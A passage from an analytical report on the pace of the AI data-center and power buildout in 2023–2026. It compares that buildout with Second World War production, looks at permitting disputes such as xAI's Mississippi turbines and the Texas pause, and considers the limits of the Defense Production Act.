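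Wartime speed also did harm. Accidents killed roughly 18,000 American workers a year in 1942 and 1943, up from around 16,000 a year before rearmament. Part of the increase came from having more people at work, but many of them were new to dangerous machinery. Officials also wasted money on a huge shipyard in New Orleans, which they cancelled in July 1942 while builders were still working on it, because there wasn't enough steel for the ships.

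### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It originally included powers to requisition property and control prices and wages, but Congress let those lapse in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills on his own authority.

Three main powers remain. The government can attach a priority rating to an order, which the supplier must generally accept and fill before unrated orders. It can pay companies to expand, through loans, grants and promises to buy. And it can set up voluntary agreements in which competitors plan production together without breaking antitrust law.

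Recent presidents have used the money for a wide range of purposes. The government used the Act during the COVID-19 pandemic to expand production of protective equipment, according to NCTO's *U.S. Textile Industry Applauds Presidential Determination Granting Access To Key Defense Funding* (2026), a statement from a trade group. The group was welcoming a February 2026 decision that made some makers of military clothing eligible for funding. In October, the government put money into a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

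In *The Defense Production Act*, a critical essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that administrations of both parties have stretched the law's meaning of national defense to subsidize favored industries. That criticism is also evidence that a president could easily find a legal basis for subsidizing gearbox plants. The amount would depend on Congress, and the favored projects might not address what was holding back production.

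The government's response to a munitions shortage in 2026 was surprisingly mild. During the war with Iran, American forces may have used more than half their stocks of four important munitions, according to an analysis reported in CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act in June. In the memo he signed, he blamed fragile supply chains, limited capacity and parts with long lead times, according to Edwards (2026) in *Michael Cadenazzi*. But he used the Act's voluntary agreements, which bring companies together to discuss such problems. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reports that this step took nine months to prepare. Denain and Rivière think a Chinese company can build and test a whole factory in the same time.

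The forecast AI 2027 describes a White House plan to take data centers from trailing AI companies and give them to the leader, which would raise the leader's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. The Act would not easily support this plan because its power to requisition has lapsed. Officials would probably have to order the other companies to serve the leader first, and those companies would challenge the order in court.

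A priority rating also can't produce a part that nobody has made, because it only changes the order in which customers are served. The Act gives the president no power to assign workers to a plant, make a county change its zoning or set aside the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution.

### Federal orders and the permits they miss

Trump has tried to speed up permitting. He declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, and that April the Interior Department announced that it would finish some environmental reviews of energy projects in 14 days and the most detailed ones in about 28. In July 2025 he ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centers that cost at least $500 million or need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and to offer federal land for them.

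These orders could save years for a project that needs a full federal review. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that full reviews completed between 2010 and 2018 averaged four and a half years. Construction of SunZia, a power line from New Mexico to Arizona, began about 15 years after its 2008 application.

But a private data center on private land usually needs no federal environmental review. If it burns gas for power, it needs an air permit, normally from a state or county agency. It often also needs a zoning decision from local politicians. The Clean Air Act gives agencies up to a year to decide on a complete application for a large new source of pollution. In 2025 the county that includes Memphis took about six months to approve 15 gas turbines for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

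Zoning can take longer and is harder to predict. Officials in Prince William County, Virginia, approved a vast group of data centers called the Digital Gateway in December 2023. In August 2025 a judge cancelled the approval because the county hadn't given the public proper notice.

### The turbines near Memphis

xAI's experience shows how much time a company can gain by building before anyone has settled whether it needs a permit. At its first Memphis data center, it ran as many as 35 turbines that the civil rights group NAACP said were unpermitted. It later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

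For its second data center, Colossus 2, the company put turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile away across the state line. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental agency told the company that it didn't need air permits for them because each would stay on a trailer, which made them "mobile" and "temporary." According to the NAACP's complaint, as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026), the company installed the turbines between August 1 and December 18, 2025. By April 2026 the site had at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts.

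A reasonable estimate is that waiting for air permits would have delayed the start of xAI's Southaven turbines by about six months if approval had taken as long as it did in Memphis, or perhaps a year if the agency had used all the time the law allows. The NAACP says the early start has harmed people nearby. It estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and that the enlarged plant could emit more than 5,000. No court has yet ruled on those figures.

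The NAACP sued in April 2026, more than eight months after the first turbines arrived, but the company kept expanding. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026) reports 59 turbines in July, and Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports 69 in October.

In June the Justice Department tried to end the case, calling the data center "a matter of paramount national security." Judge Debra Brown let the department join the case in October but refused to let it dismiss the suit, because Congress had given private citizens the right to sue even when the government chose not to. On October 30 she also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules. By then 15 months had passed since the first installation,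 and she had not yet decided whether to order an immediate halt.

So far the law has worked slowly against a company that didn't wait for permits, and the federal government hasn't been able to remove the legal risk. In August the company said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted plant, which could take at least a year. The permanent turbines have air permits but are late, and Mississippi has let some of the temporary ones run for five months beyond the usual 12. Turbine supply now seems to be the bottleneck, rather than permitting. The Vanguard USA cites a report from Oak Ridge, a federal laboratory, that puts the wait for some large gas turbines at more than five years.

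### The Texas pause

Texas had been one of the most welcoming states for data centers. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's electricity regulators and ERCOT, the operator of its main power grid, to audit every data center seeking a connection. ERCOT immediately paused its first group study of large power users and stopped letting data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more switch on.

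The audit asked developers about their power and water use, tax breaks, owners and plans to limit noise and traffic. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) said nobody knew how long the audit would take and advised lenders to plan for open-ended delays. It added that the pause might not cover sites in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or sites that generated all their own power. The pause therefore gave developers another reason to burn gas on site, as xAI does.

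On September 21 Abbott closed part of that route by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers until ERCOT had finished its review, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*. Campaigners soon noticed that the agency was still clearing some construction permits. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a reprint of a Texas Tribune story, reports that the agency then shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications for staff to review.

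Abbott lost reelection on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep data-center approvals on hold until legislators passed new laws. Ten days later his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had collected the information it needed about the effects on communities. The agency was issuing permits again by November 16, eight weeks after the order. One of the first went to SpaceX, which now owns xAI, for a $24 billion data center at its Texas base, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

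The pause on grid connections has lasted longer. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign that ERCOT had lifted it by November 28, almost 17 weeks after it began. ERCOT's reports were due on December 10, and regulators planned to discuss them a week later. Hinojosa takes office in January.

Paperwork explains only part of this delay. By November 5, 93% of the 465 projects in the audit had answered ERCOT's questions, but they still couldn't connect. Abbott had legitimate questions about a queue that held far more requests than the grid could serve, but opposition to data centers had also been growing all year among Democrats and Republicans.

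### How much of the delay is paperwork?

| Delay | Main cause | Would faster paperwork have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit for 15 Memphis turbines | Application and review, during a local dispute | Probably |
| Southaven lawsuit | Opposition to unpermitted pollution | No |
| Permanent Southaven turbines | Late plant, with permits already granted | No |
| Texas grid pause | Grid concerns and public opposition | A little |
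| Digital Gateway rezoning | Opponents who found a faulty public notice | Perhaps |

These disputes are prominent, so they exaggerate how often opposition is to blame. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson of Stanford University provide better evidence from large energy and transport projects that had completed detailed federal reviews. In 2023 they reported that opponents had challenged 28% of the projects in court, but 64% of the solar projects. Most projects faced no lawsuit, and faster paperwork could have helped them. But the effects of paperwork and lawsuits are hard to separate, because agencies write longer reviews partly to protect themselves in court.

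AI that drafts permit applications would save time mainly on projects that few people oppose. It could also check a county's public notices and catch the kind of mistake that undid the Digital Gateway approval. But it wouldn't shorten a legally required comment period, and opponents could use the same tools to write objections. In the two-year factory example from the discussion of AI planning, permits and contracts took four months, including one and a half months of thinking. If AI did that thinking instantly, the factory would open only 6% sooner.

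A company could move to a more permissive place instead. xAI did so by crossing into Mississippi, where regulators were more accommodating, but it was still subject to federal law. A permissive place can also become stricter, as Texas did, especially when many developers arrive at once. A company that moved abroad would escape American courts, but its factory might be farther from its suppliers and customers.

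Special economic zones like those in AI 2027 are a more ambitious answer. They would deal with the paperwork thoroughly, but in the United States, Congress would have to set aside federal pollution law and might also have to override state and local rules. Starbase, the Texas town where SpaceX is planning its data center, is a little like such a zone. Its voters, most of them SpaceX employees, made it a city in 2025, which gave them control over local zoning. SpaceX still needed a state air permit, and people elsewhere in the county had protested the data center.

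A zone would work best on empty land, where nobody nearby would have much reason to object. As it grew, it would need power lines, mines and water from outside, and people living in those areas could still vote and sue. The scenario assumes that very high pay and skillful political work by AI would keep them content. That might happen, but waiving permits wouldn't secure their support.

AI systems that advised workers in existing factories would avoid many of these problems, since nobody would have to build anything. Forethought thinks this stage could in principle arrive quite quickly, but expects regulation and how well people adapt to affect the pace. Disputes would probably be about cameras and sensors that monitor workers all day, which unions might resist as strongly as neighbors resist turbines.

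### Would authoritarian states have an advantage?

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill consider whether authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and could dominate industrially even without building the most capable AI. Such an advantage could plausibly come from the power to ignore objections. A government that controls the courts and doesn't face real elections could have kept the Southaven turbines running and the Texas grid open.

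The record of economic growth only partly supports this argument. Knutsen's *Playing the long game* finds that, on the best recent evidence, democracies promote higher growth on average. But averages may be the wrong test for a race. Millemaci's *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* (2025) describes an "autocratic gamble", in which growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies. South Korea and Singapore grew very fast under authoritarian governments, while other autocracies did terribly. If several authoritarian states attempted an industrial explosion, the fastest might outpace every democracy even if most failed.

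Binder's model of the transition gives a rough idea of how much growth might speed up if permission came faster. With half of output saved, cutting the average construction delay from a year to six months brings the first doubling of electricity output forward from 5.8 years to 4.3. If two countries started at the same size and differed only in this delay, the faster one would be producing over 50% more than the slower one by the time the slower one had doubled its output. This probably overstates the authoritarian advantage, since part of the difference in construction time comes from experience and nearby suppliers.

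The model leaves out a bigger danger for democracies, which is that regulators or neighbors could block projects entirely. According to the description of Moorhouse's interview with Binder, his estimate of roughly annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation. Binder's tables include much of the cost of complying with American rules, because plants operating in 2017 had to comply with them, but they omit factories that were blocked from opening. A rule that makes a power station 10% more expensive slows growth slightly, whereas a ban on new grid connections could halt it.

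Democracies could also hold back their rivals. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* suggests that the most likely way for a leading country to pull far ahead is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips. An authoritarian government could approve a robot factory in a day and still lack the computing power to run it. The United States also gave its government sweeping economic powers in 1942 while still holding elections, and voters who felt equally threatened might accept such powers again.

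## What does the data-center and power buildout of 2023–2026 show?

AI companies have set off one production ramp at close to wartime speed, without any government ordering factories to switch products. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sold about three times as many AI chips in 2024 as in 2023. The power industry has expanded far more slowly, partly because its suppliers doubt that the boom will last.

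### What the buildout can test

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 caused a demand shock much like the ones Denain and Rivière studied. Within months, buyers wanted more AI chips than suppliers could deliver, and the largest buyers had plenty of cash. The buildout that followed is a good test of how fast companies can expand when customers will pay heavily for speed but nobody can requisition a supplier's plant.

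The 2023–2026 buildout can only help settle whether peacetime companies under human management can reach wartime rates. It does not test AI-directed production, because although engineers use AI tools to write software, lay out chips and plan construction, people still run the chip factories, pour the concrete and connect the cables. We therefore cannot conclude from fast growth in chips that AI speeds up factories, or from slow growth in electricity that AI-directed builders would be slow.

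### From one site to the whole grid

The narrowest measures show the fastest growth. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) fitted growth rates to 57 clusters of AI chips that opened between 2019 and early 2025 and ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they opened. The rates for the largest single site come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the rate for chip sales is an Epoch AI estimate from October 2026.

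The data on American power plants come from *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), an outlook by the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA). National Law Review's *The Grid's First-Half 2026 Fuel Mix* (2026) gives the EIA's figures for total American power demand. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centers worldwide used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025.

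| What is counted | Period | Annual multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the largest site | Since August 2024 | 3.3 | 7 months |
| Computing power of leading clusters | 2019–25 | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold worldwide | Since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Power capacity of the largest site | Since mid-2024 | 2.3 | 10 months |
| Power needs of leading clusters | 2019–25 | 2.0 | 12 months |
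| Hardware cost of leading clusters | 2019–25 | 1.9 | 13 months |
| Capital spending by four large companies | 2025 to plans for 2026 | 1.8 | 15 months |
| Number of chips in leading clusters | 2019–25 | 1.6 | 18 months |
| US generating capacity added | 2025 to plans for 2026 | 1.6 | 17 months |
| World data-center electricity use | 2024–25 | 1.17 | 4.4 years |
| US electricity demand | First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 1.01 | 70 years |

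Some rows measure a year's output, while others measure an existing total. The wartime aircraft figures are for yearly output, so the fairest comparisons are with chips sold, money spent and generating capacity added. The distinction matters most for electricity. American developers added 53 gigawatts (GW) of capacity in 2025 and planned to add 86 GW in 2026, but the country already has about 1,300 GW, judging by the figures in UA.News' *US renewables could overtake gas in installed capacity in 2027*. Completing the whole plan would enlarge the system by less than 7% in a year, before subtracting retired plants.

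Developers probably won't complete everything they plan for 2026. In mid-2025, they expected to add 64 GW that year, according to EIA (2025), and they finished 83% of it. The same share of the 2026 plan would be 71 GW, or 1.3 times what they completed in 2025. Batteries account for about 24 GW of the 2026 plan, but operators had installed only 8.3 GW by the end of June. That pace doesn't rule out completing the plan, since many projects open late in the year.

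Capacity also overstates new supply. Solar farms and batteries make up 79% of the capacity planned for 2026, but solar farms produce nothing at night and batteries only store power from other sources. IFP, an American think tank, called power availability the main technological barrier to building AI data centers in the United States. It compared a possible increase of more than 130 GW in AI's worldwide power needs by 2030 with a forecast increase of only 30 GW in American generation. The plants and batteries added in 2025 have a capacity of 53 GW but will supply much less than that on average, so they don't refute the forecast.

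However, the 1% growth in American power demand doesn't measure how fast the grid could expand. The increase was about 4.7 GW of continuous supply, roughly what four or five of the largest AI data centers could draw, and most other customers didn't want much more electricity than the year before. Some of the new solar and wind power also replaced coal generation, which fell 10%.

An AI company can expand its computing capacity faster than the world's total grows by taking a larger share of that total. OpenAI used 0.2 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and 0.6 GW a year later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. It could triple its capacity in a year because it rents from companies such as Microsoft that already had chips or could buy them. Epoch AI points out that the leading AI companies will lose this advantage once they use most of the world's supply. To keep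 growing as fast as before, they would then need total production to grow faster, which Epoch AI thinks would require dramatic changes in the economy.

### Chips, watts and dollars

Growth in computing power overstates growth in chip production, because each new generation of chips does more calculations per chip. The table uses Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of chip sales by model to separate the two, showing Nvidia's growth by four measures. The power rating is the most electricity the chips can draw continuously, and the value is the number of each model sold multiplied by its approximate average price.

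| Nvidia's AI chips | 2023 to 2024 | First nine months of 2024 to the same months of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3.0x | 1.25x |
| Power rating | 3.1x | 2.0x |
| Value | 2.9x | 1.8x |
| Computing power | 3.0x | 2.9x |

In 2024 the four measures agree because Nvidia was selling mostly the same model as the year before, the H100. In 2025 it switched to a new generation, Blackwell, and the measures diverged. The number of chips rose by only a quarter, but each Blackwell chip joins two large pieces of silicon where the H100 had one. Output doubled whether measured by pieces of silicon or by power rating.

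The shift to bigger chips resembles the shift from trainers to bombers in American aircraft production. Counting chips understates the work the factories did in 2025 because the later chips were bigger, while measuring computing power overstates it because part of the gain came from better design rather than more factory work. The best estimate is that physical production doubled.

The underlying figures are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the true number for a given chip could easily be 1.5 times higher or lower than estimated, though the Nvidia estimates are the most reliable. Nvidia's own accounts, which Epoch AI reproduces, provide a partial check. They show that revenue from computing products grew 2.6x in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, from $38.9 billion to $102.3 billion, somewhat less than the 2.9x in the table. The estimates also count chips when they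 are delivered, but buyers may take months to install them.

Short periods can be misleading too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's AI chips rose by about 65% in one quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while their combined computing power doubled. If shipments kept growing by 65% a quarter, they would increase more than sevenfold in a year, but such a jump often comes from a new chip entering production.

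Spending is set to grow faster in 2026 than in 2025, but growth in the computing power of new chips has slowed since 2023. Fitzgerald calculates that the four largest spenders invested 84% as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in the whole of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. They spent about $410 billion in 2025, 1.6 times as much as in 2024, and planned to spend 1.8 times that in 2026. The computing power of new chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x a year since.

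Part of the extra money went into land, buildings and power equipment that will only be useful later, and some of it probably paid for higher prices. Epoch AI sees signs that growth in computing power has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and Nvidia's next generation of chips had barely started shipping at the time. In the longer record of leading clusters, computing power grew faster than cost, so each dollar bought about 1.3 times as much computing as the year before.

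Ordinary trends have worked well for forecasting AI chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow 2.25x a year, with 1.65x coming from making more chips and the rest from making better ones, and to equal 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that Epoch AI counted just over 15 million in January 2026. Reaching 100 million from there would require growth of 2.6x a year, slightly faster than the recent trend in sales. The forecast may turn out a little high, but it is close, and the growth rate it expected for chip production was well below the rate the same team expected for robots.

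### Colossus, from a disused factory to nearly a gigawatt

xAI built its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, inside a disused appliance factory. By the company's own account, it had the first 100,000 Nvidia chips running 122 days after work began. Epoch AI dates that milestone to September 2, 2024, and finds that the site's computing power had doubled by the middle of February 2025. The company could skip the foundations, walls and roof, but it still had to bring in cooling equipment and power. It couldn't get enough electricity from the grid at first, so it used gas turbines on trailers.

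xAI's Colossus 1 stopped growing in mid-2025. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, puts its power at about 300 megawatts (MW). By then xAI was already working on a second site nearby, Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) uses satellite images and company filings to date the second site's stages. The last column gives the power available to the computing equipment.

| Date | Stage | Power |
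|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | Crews begin clearing land beside an existing building | 0 |
| September 8, 2025 | 121 chillers and a battery facility are in place; the turbines still need connections | 0 |
| October 19, 2025 | First 110,000 processors are running | 239 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | Another 110,000 are running, with a new cooling system | 490 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | At least 220,000 more are running | 946 MW |
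| February 2027 (projected) | Third building opens | 1,531 MW |

xAI again reused a building, but most of its improvisation was in the power supply, beginning with the trailer-mounted turbines in Mississippi. Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*, a less reliable account, says the company also ordered a power plant abroad because American suppliers lacked capacity, and used batteries to smooth peaks in demand. In May 2026, when campaigners asked a court to shut down the temporary turbines, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects.

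Company announcements made construction at Colossus 2 look faster than it was. On January 17, 2026, Musk called it the world's first gigawatt training cluster and said it would reach 1.5 GW in April. But 3DTested reported that satellite images suggested only about 350 MW of cooling, and Epoch AI estimated the computing equipment's power that week at 239 MW. The site came close to a gigawatt five months after Musk's announcement, and Epoch AI now expects it to reach 1.5 GW ten months later than he said. A forecaster who takes construction times from press statements will get rates that are too high.

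Even on the slower dates, less than eight months passed between clearing the land and running the first processors, and capacity then quadrupled in another eight. Ford started production at Willow Run about as quickly, but then took more than two years to reach full speed. xAI probably expanded Colossus faster because it was installing chips, turbines and chillers that other companies had already done the hard work of manufacturing, whereas Ford had to learn to make bombers. Data centers are therefore a reasonable precedent for how quickly builders could put up the shell of a robot factory, but a poor one for how soon its production line would work well.

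Other companies have built at similar speed. Epoch AI (2025) found that builders can complete a gigawatt-scale data center in two years or less. When Epoch AI estimates a site's opening date, it normally allows 150 days after the roof is finished for installing and connecting the equipment. Even an AI-directed crew that put up buildings instantly would therefore have months of work left.

By November 2026, a data center that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken Colossus 2 in power capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts it at 1,037 MW, though the error on such estimates is often larger than the gap between the two sites. Pilz and colleagues' trend, which starts from 300 MW in March 2025, predicts about 950 MW for November 2026.

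Known plans suggest that growth at single sites may slow. The largest project on Epoch AI's list, a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. That would be growth of about 1.7x a year from the current record, compared with 2.3x a year since mid-2024. Companies may still announce larger sites, and they can train a model across several sites. Pilz and colleagues expected power to be the main constraint by 2030, when a leading cluster on their trend would need 9 GW, the output of as many as nine nuclear reactors.

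### What held growth back

At first, buyers were waiting mainly for chips. An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of very fast memory, and joining them, a step called advanced packaging, requires specialized equipment. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does most of this work for Nvidia. It roughly doubled its packaging capacity in 2024 and set out to double it again in 2025. Nvidia's physical output grew at about the same rate that year. TSMC's total revenue rose by only about 30% in 2024, so AI chip production could grow much faster than TSMC as a whole.

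Memory has been harder to expand. Three companies make nearly all the fast memory in AI chips, and a new memory factory takes years to build. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three, expected the industry's total memory shipments to grow by about 20% in 2026. Supply to AI customers could grow faster than that only if other buyers got a smaller share. The same month, Micron announced that it would close its consumer memory business so that it could supply larger customers. This is the closest parallel in the buildout to the wartime halt in car production, although Micron acted because other customers would pay more, not because a government ordered it.

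A shortage of chips also seems to explain why China hasn't built data centers as large as America's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. Chinese builders are fast, but American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy.

Once companies had the chips, they needed power. US developers had plans for 51.6 GW of fossil-fuel plants at the start of 2025 and cancelled only 1.5 GW that year, according to *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026). Yet US gas capacity rose by just 5.3 GW in the year to about September 2026. Taylor and Reolfi name the limited supply of gas turbines as one obstacle. In late 2025, GE Vernova, the largest American gas-turbine manufacturer, planned to raise its yearly output from 20 GW in mid-2026 to 24 GW in mid-2028, or about 1.1x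 a year.

Solar panels and batteries were easier to get because factories already made both in very large quantities. In the year to September 2026, the United States added more than 62 GW of renewable energy and large batteries, over 20 times the net increase in fossil and nuclear capacity, according to UA.News' *US renewables and storage added 20 times more capacity*. The same agency forecasts suggest battery capacity will grow another 44% in the following year. That is faster growth than gas turbine makers plan, but data centers run day and night, and batteries that last a few hours can't power them through a week of cloudy weather.

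Developers then have to connect all this to the grid. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at about two and a half years. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory finds that power plants completed in recent years typically took about five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating, up from less than two years in 2008. Power plants and data centers apply for connections separately, but both may need the same new lines and substations.

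The work also needs electricians, whose apprenticeships usually last four or five years. Contractors can hire them away from other building sites by paying more, but someone who began training when ChatGPT appeared might not have qualified by the end of 2026. Wartime aircraft makers divided jobs into simple steps for new workers, but this is harder to do with high-voltage wiring because it differs from site to site and mistakes can be fatal.

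### Why suppliers didn't expand faster

Turbine makers have been through a boom like this before. American developers added 58 GW of generating capacity in 2002, 57 GW of it gas-fired. Orders then collapsed, leaving manufacturers with far more factory space than they needed. After another slump in the 2010s, General Electric announced in 2017 that it would cut 12,000 jobs in its power business. The memory industry's last glut was more recent, and Micron lost almost $6 billion in its 2023 financial year.

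These companies have good reasons to be careful. Suppose a turbine maker can spend $1 billion on a plant that takes two years to open and then earns $300 million a year for as long as the boom lasts. The company recovers its money only if the boom lasts more than five years from the day it decides to build. If the boom ends after four years, the company loses $400 million. If the company doesn't build, it can still charge more for the turbines it already makes.

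Orders are also an unreliable guide to what customers will need. Data-center developers often ask several utilities to serve the same project, then build in only one place. A utility that planned for every request would build far too much capacity, so utilities and their suppliers discount these requests. Taylor and Reolfi list uncertainty about data-center demand among the challenges for new fossil plants. Even if AI spotted the duplicates, it couldn't predict for a turbine maker whether AI companies will still be able to pay in 2032.

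Chip designers have been much bolder, and some are helping their customers raise money. Meta planned to issue $95 billion of securities with the support of Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua. But chip designers mostly leave manufacturing to others, so they would have fewer empty factories if demand fell. They also earn very high profits on each chip, so a lost sale costs them more than it costs a transformer maker.

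Advance payments or long contracts can reassure a supplier, but only if it expects its customers to survive. Epoch AI studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in AI computing. This seems right for data centers, but it doesn't follow for their suppliers' suppliers. An AI company can raise billions for chips while a maker of the special steel used in transformers sees no reason to build another mill.

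### Has anything matched the wartime record?

AI chips have roughly matched wartime averages on physical measures, but no series has clearly passed them on a like-for-like basis.

| Basis of comparison | Second World War | AI buildout |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units, fastest year | Military planes, 1941: 3.2x | Nvidia's AI chips, 2024: 3.0x |
| Physical size, average per year | Aircraft by weight, 1940–44: 2.6x | Nvidia's AI chips by power rating, 2023–25: about 2.5x |
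| Money, average per year | Aircraft by value, 1940–44: 2.3x | Four companies' capital spending, 2024–26: 1.7x |

The power-rating figure combines one full year with the first nine months of the next and covers only about half as long a period as the aircraft figure. It also includes the unusually fast growth of 2024. The 2.5x annual growth in computing power since then reflects better design as well as more production. Dividing it by the 1.34x annual improvement in computing per watt that Pilz and colleagues found gives physical growth of about 1.9x a year. American munitions production as a whole grew at the same average rate from 1941 to 1944.

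The sixfold growth in new computing power in 2023 looks higher than most wartime rates mainly because it started from a low base, like the eightfold growth in heavy bombers in 1942. Nvidia had only just introduced the H100, which was several times as powerful as the chip it replaced.

Suppliers further from the finished product grew more slowly in both the wartime ramp and the current buildout. From 1941 to 1944, American aluminum output rose by about 1.4x a year and steel output by less than 3%. In the buildout, the annual figures are about 2x for advanced packaging, 1.2x for memory and perhaps 1.3x for new generating capacity. By this rough comparison, commercial suppliers have responded about as well as wartime ones did without being ordered to, though their task was easier because the program was smaller. The power industry is the clearest disappointment, since it added less capacity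 in 2025 than in 2002.

The aircraft industry also kept growing quickly after it had become a much larger part of the economy. Military planes rose from about 0.5% of American GDP in 1940 to more than 7% in 1944, while the four companies' total planned investment for 2026 is about 2.3% of GDP. Chip makers have shown that a commercial industry can roughly double its physical output every year while still small, but they have not yet had to do so at the size American aircraft production reached.
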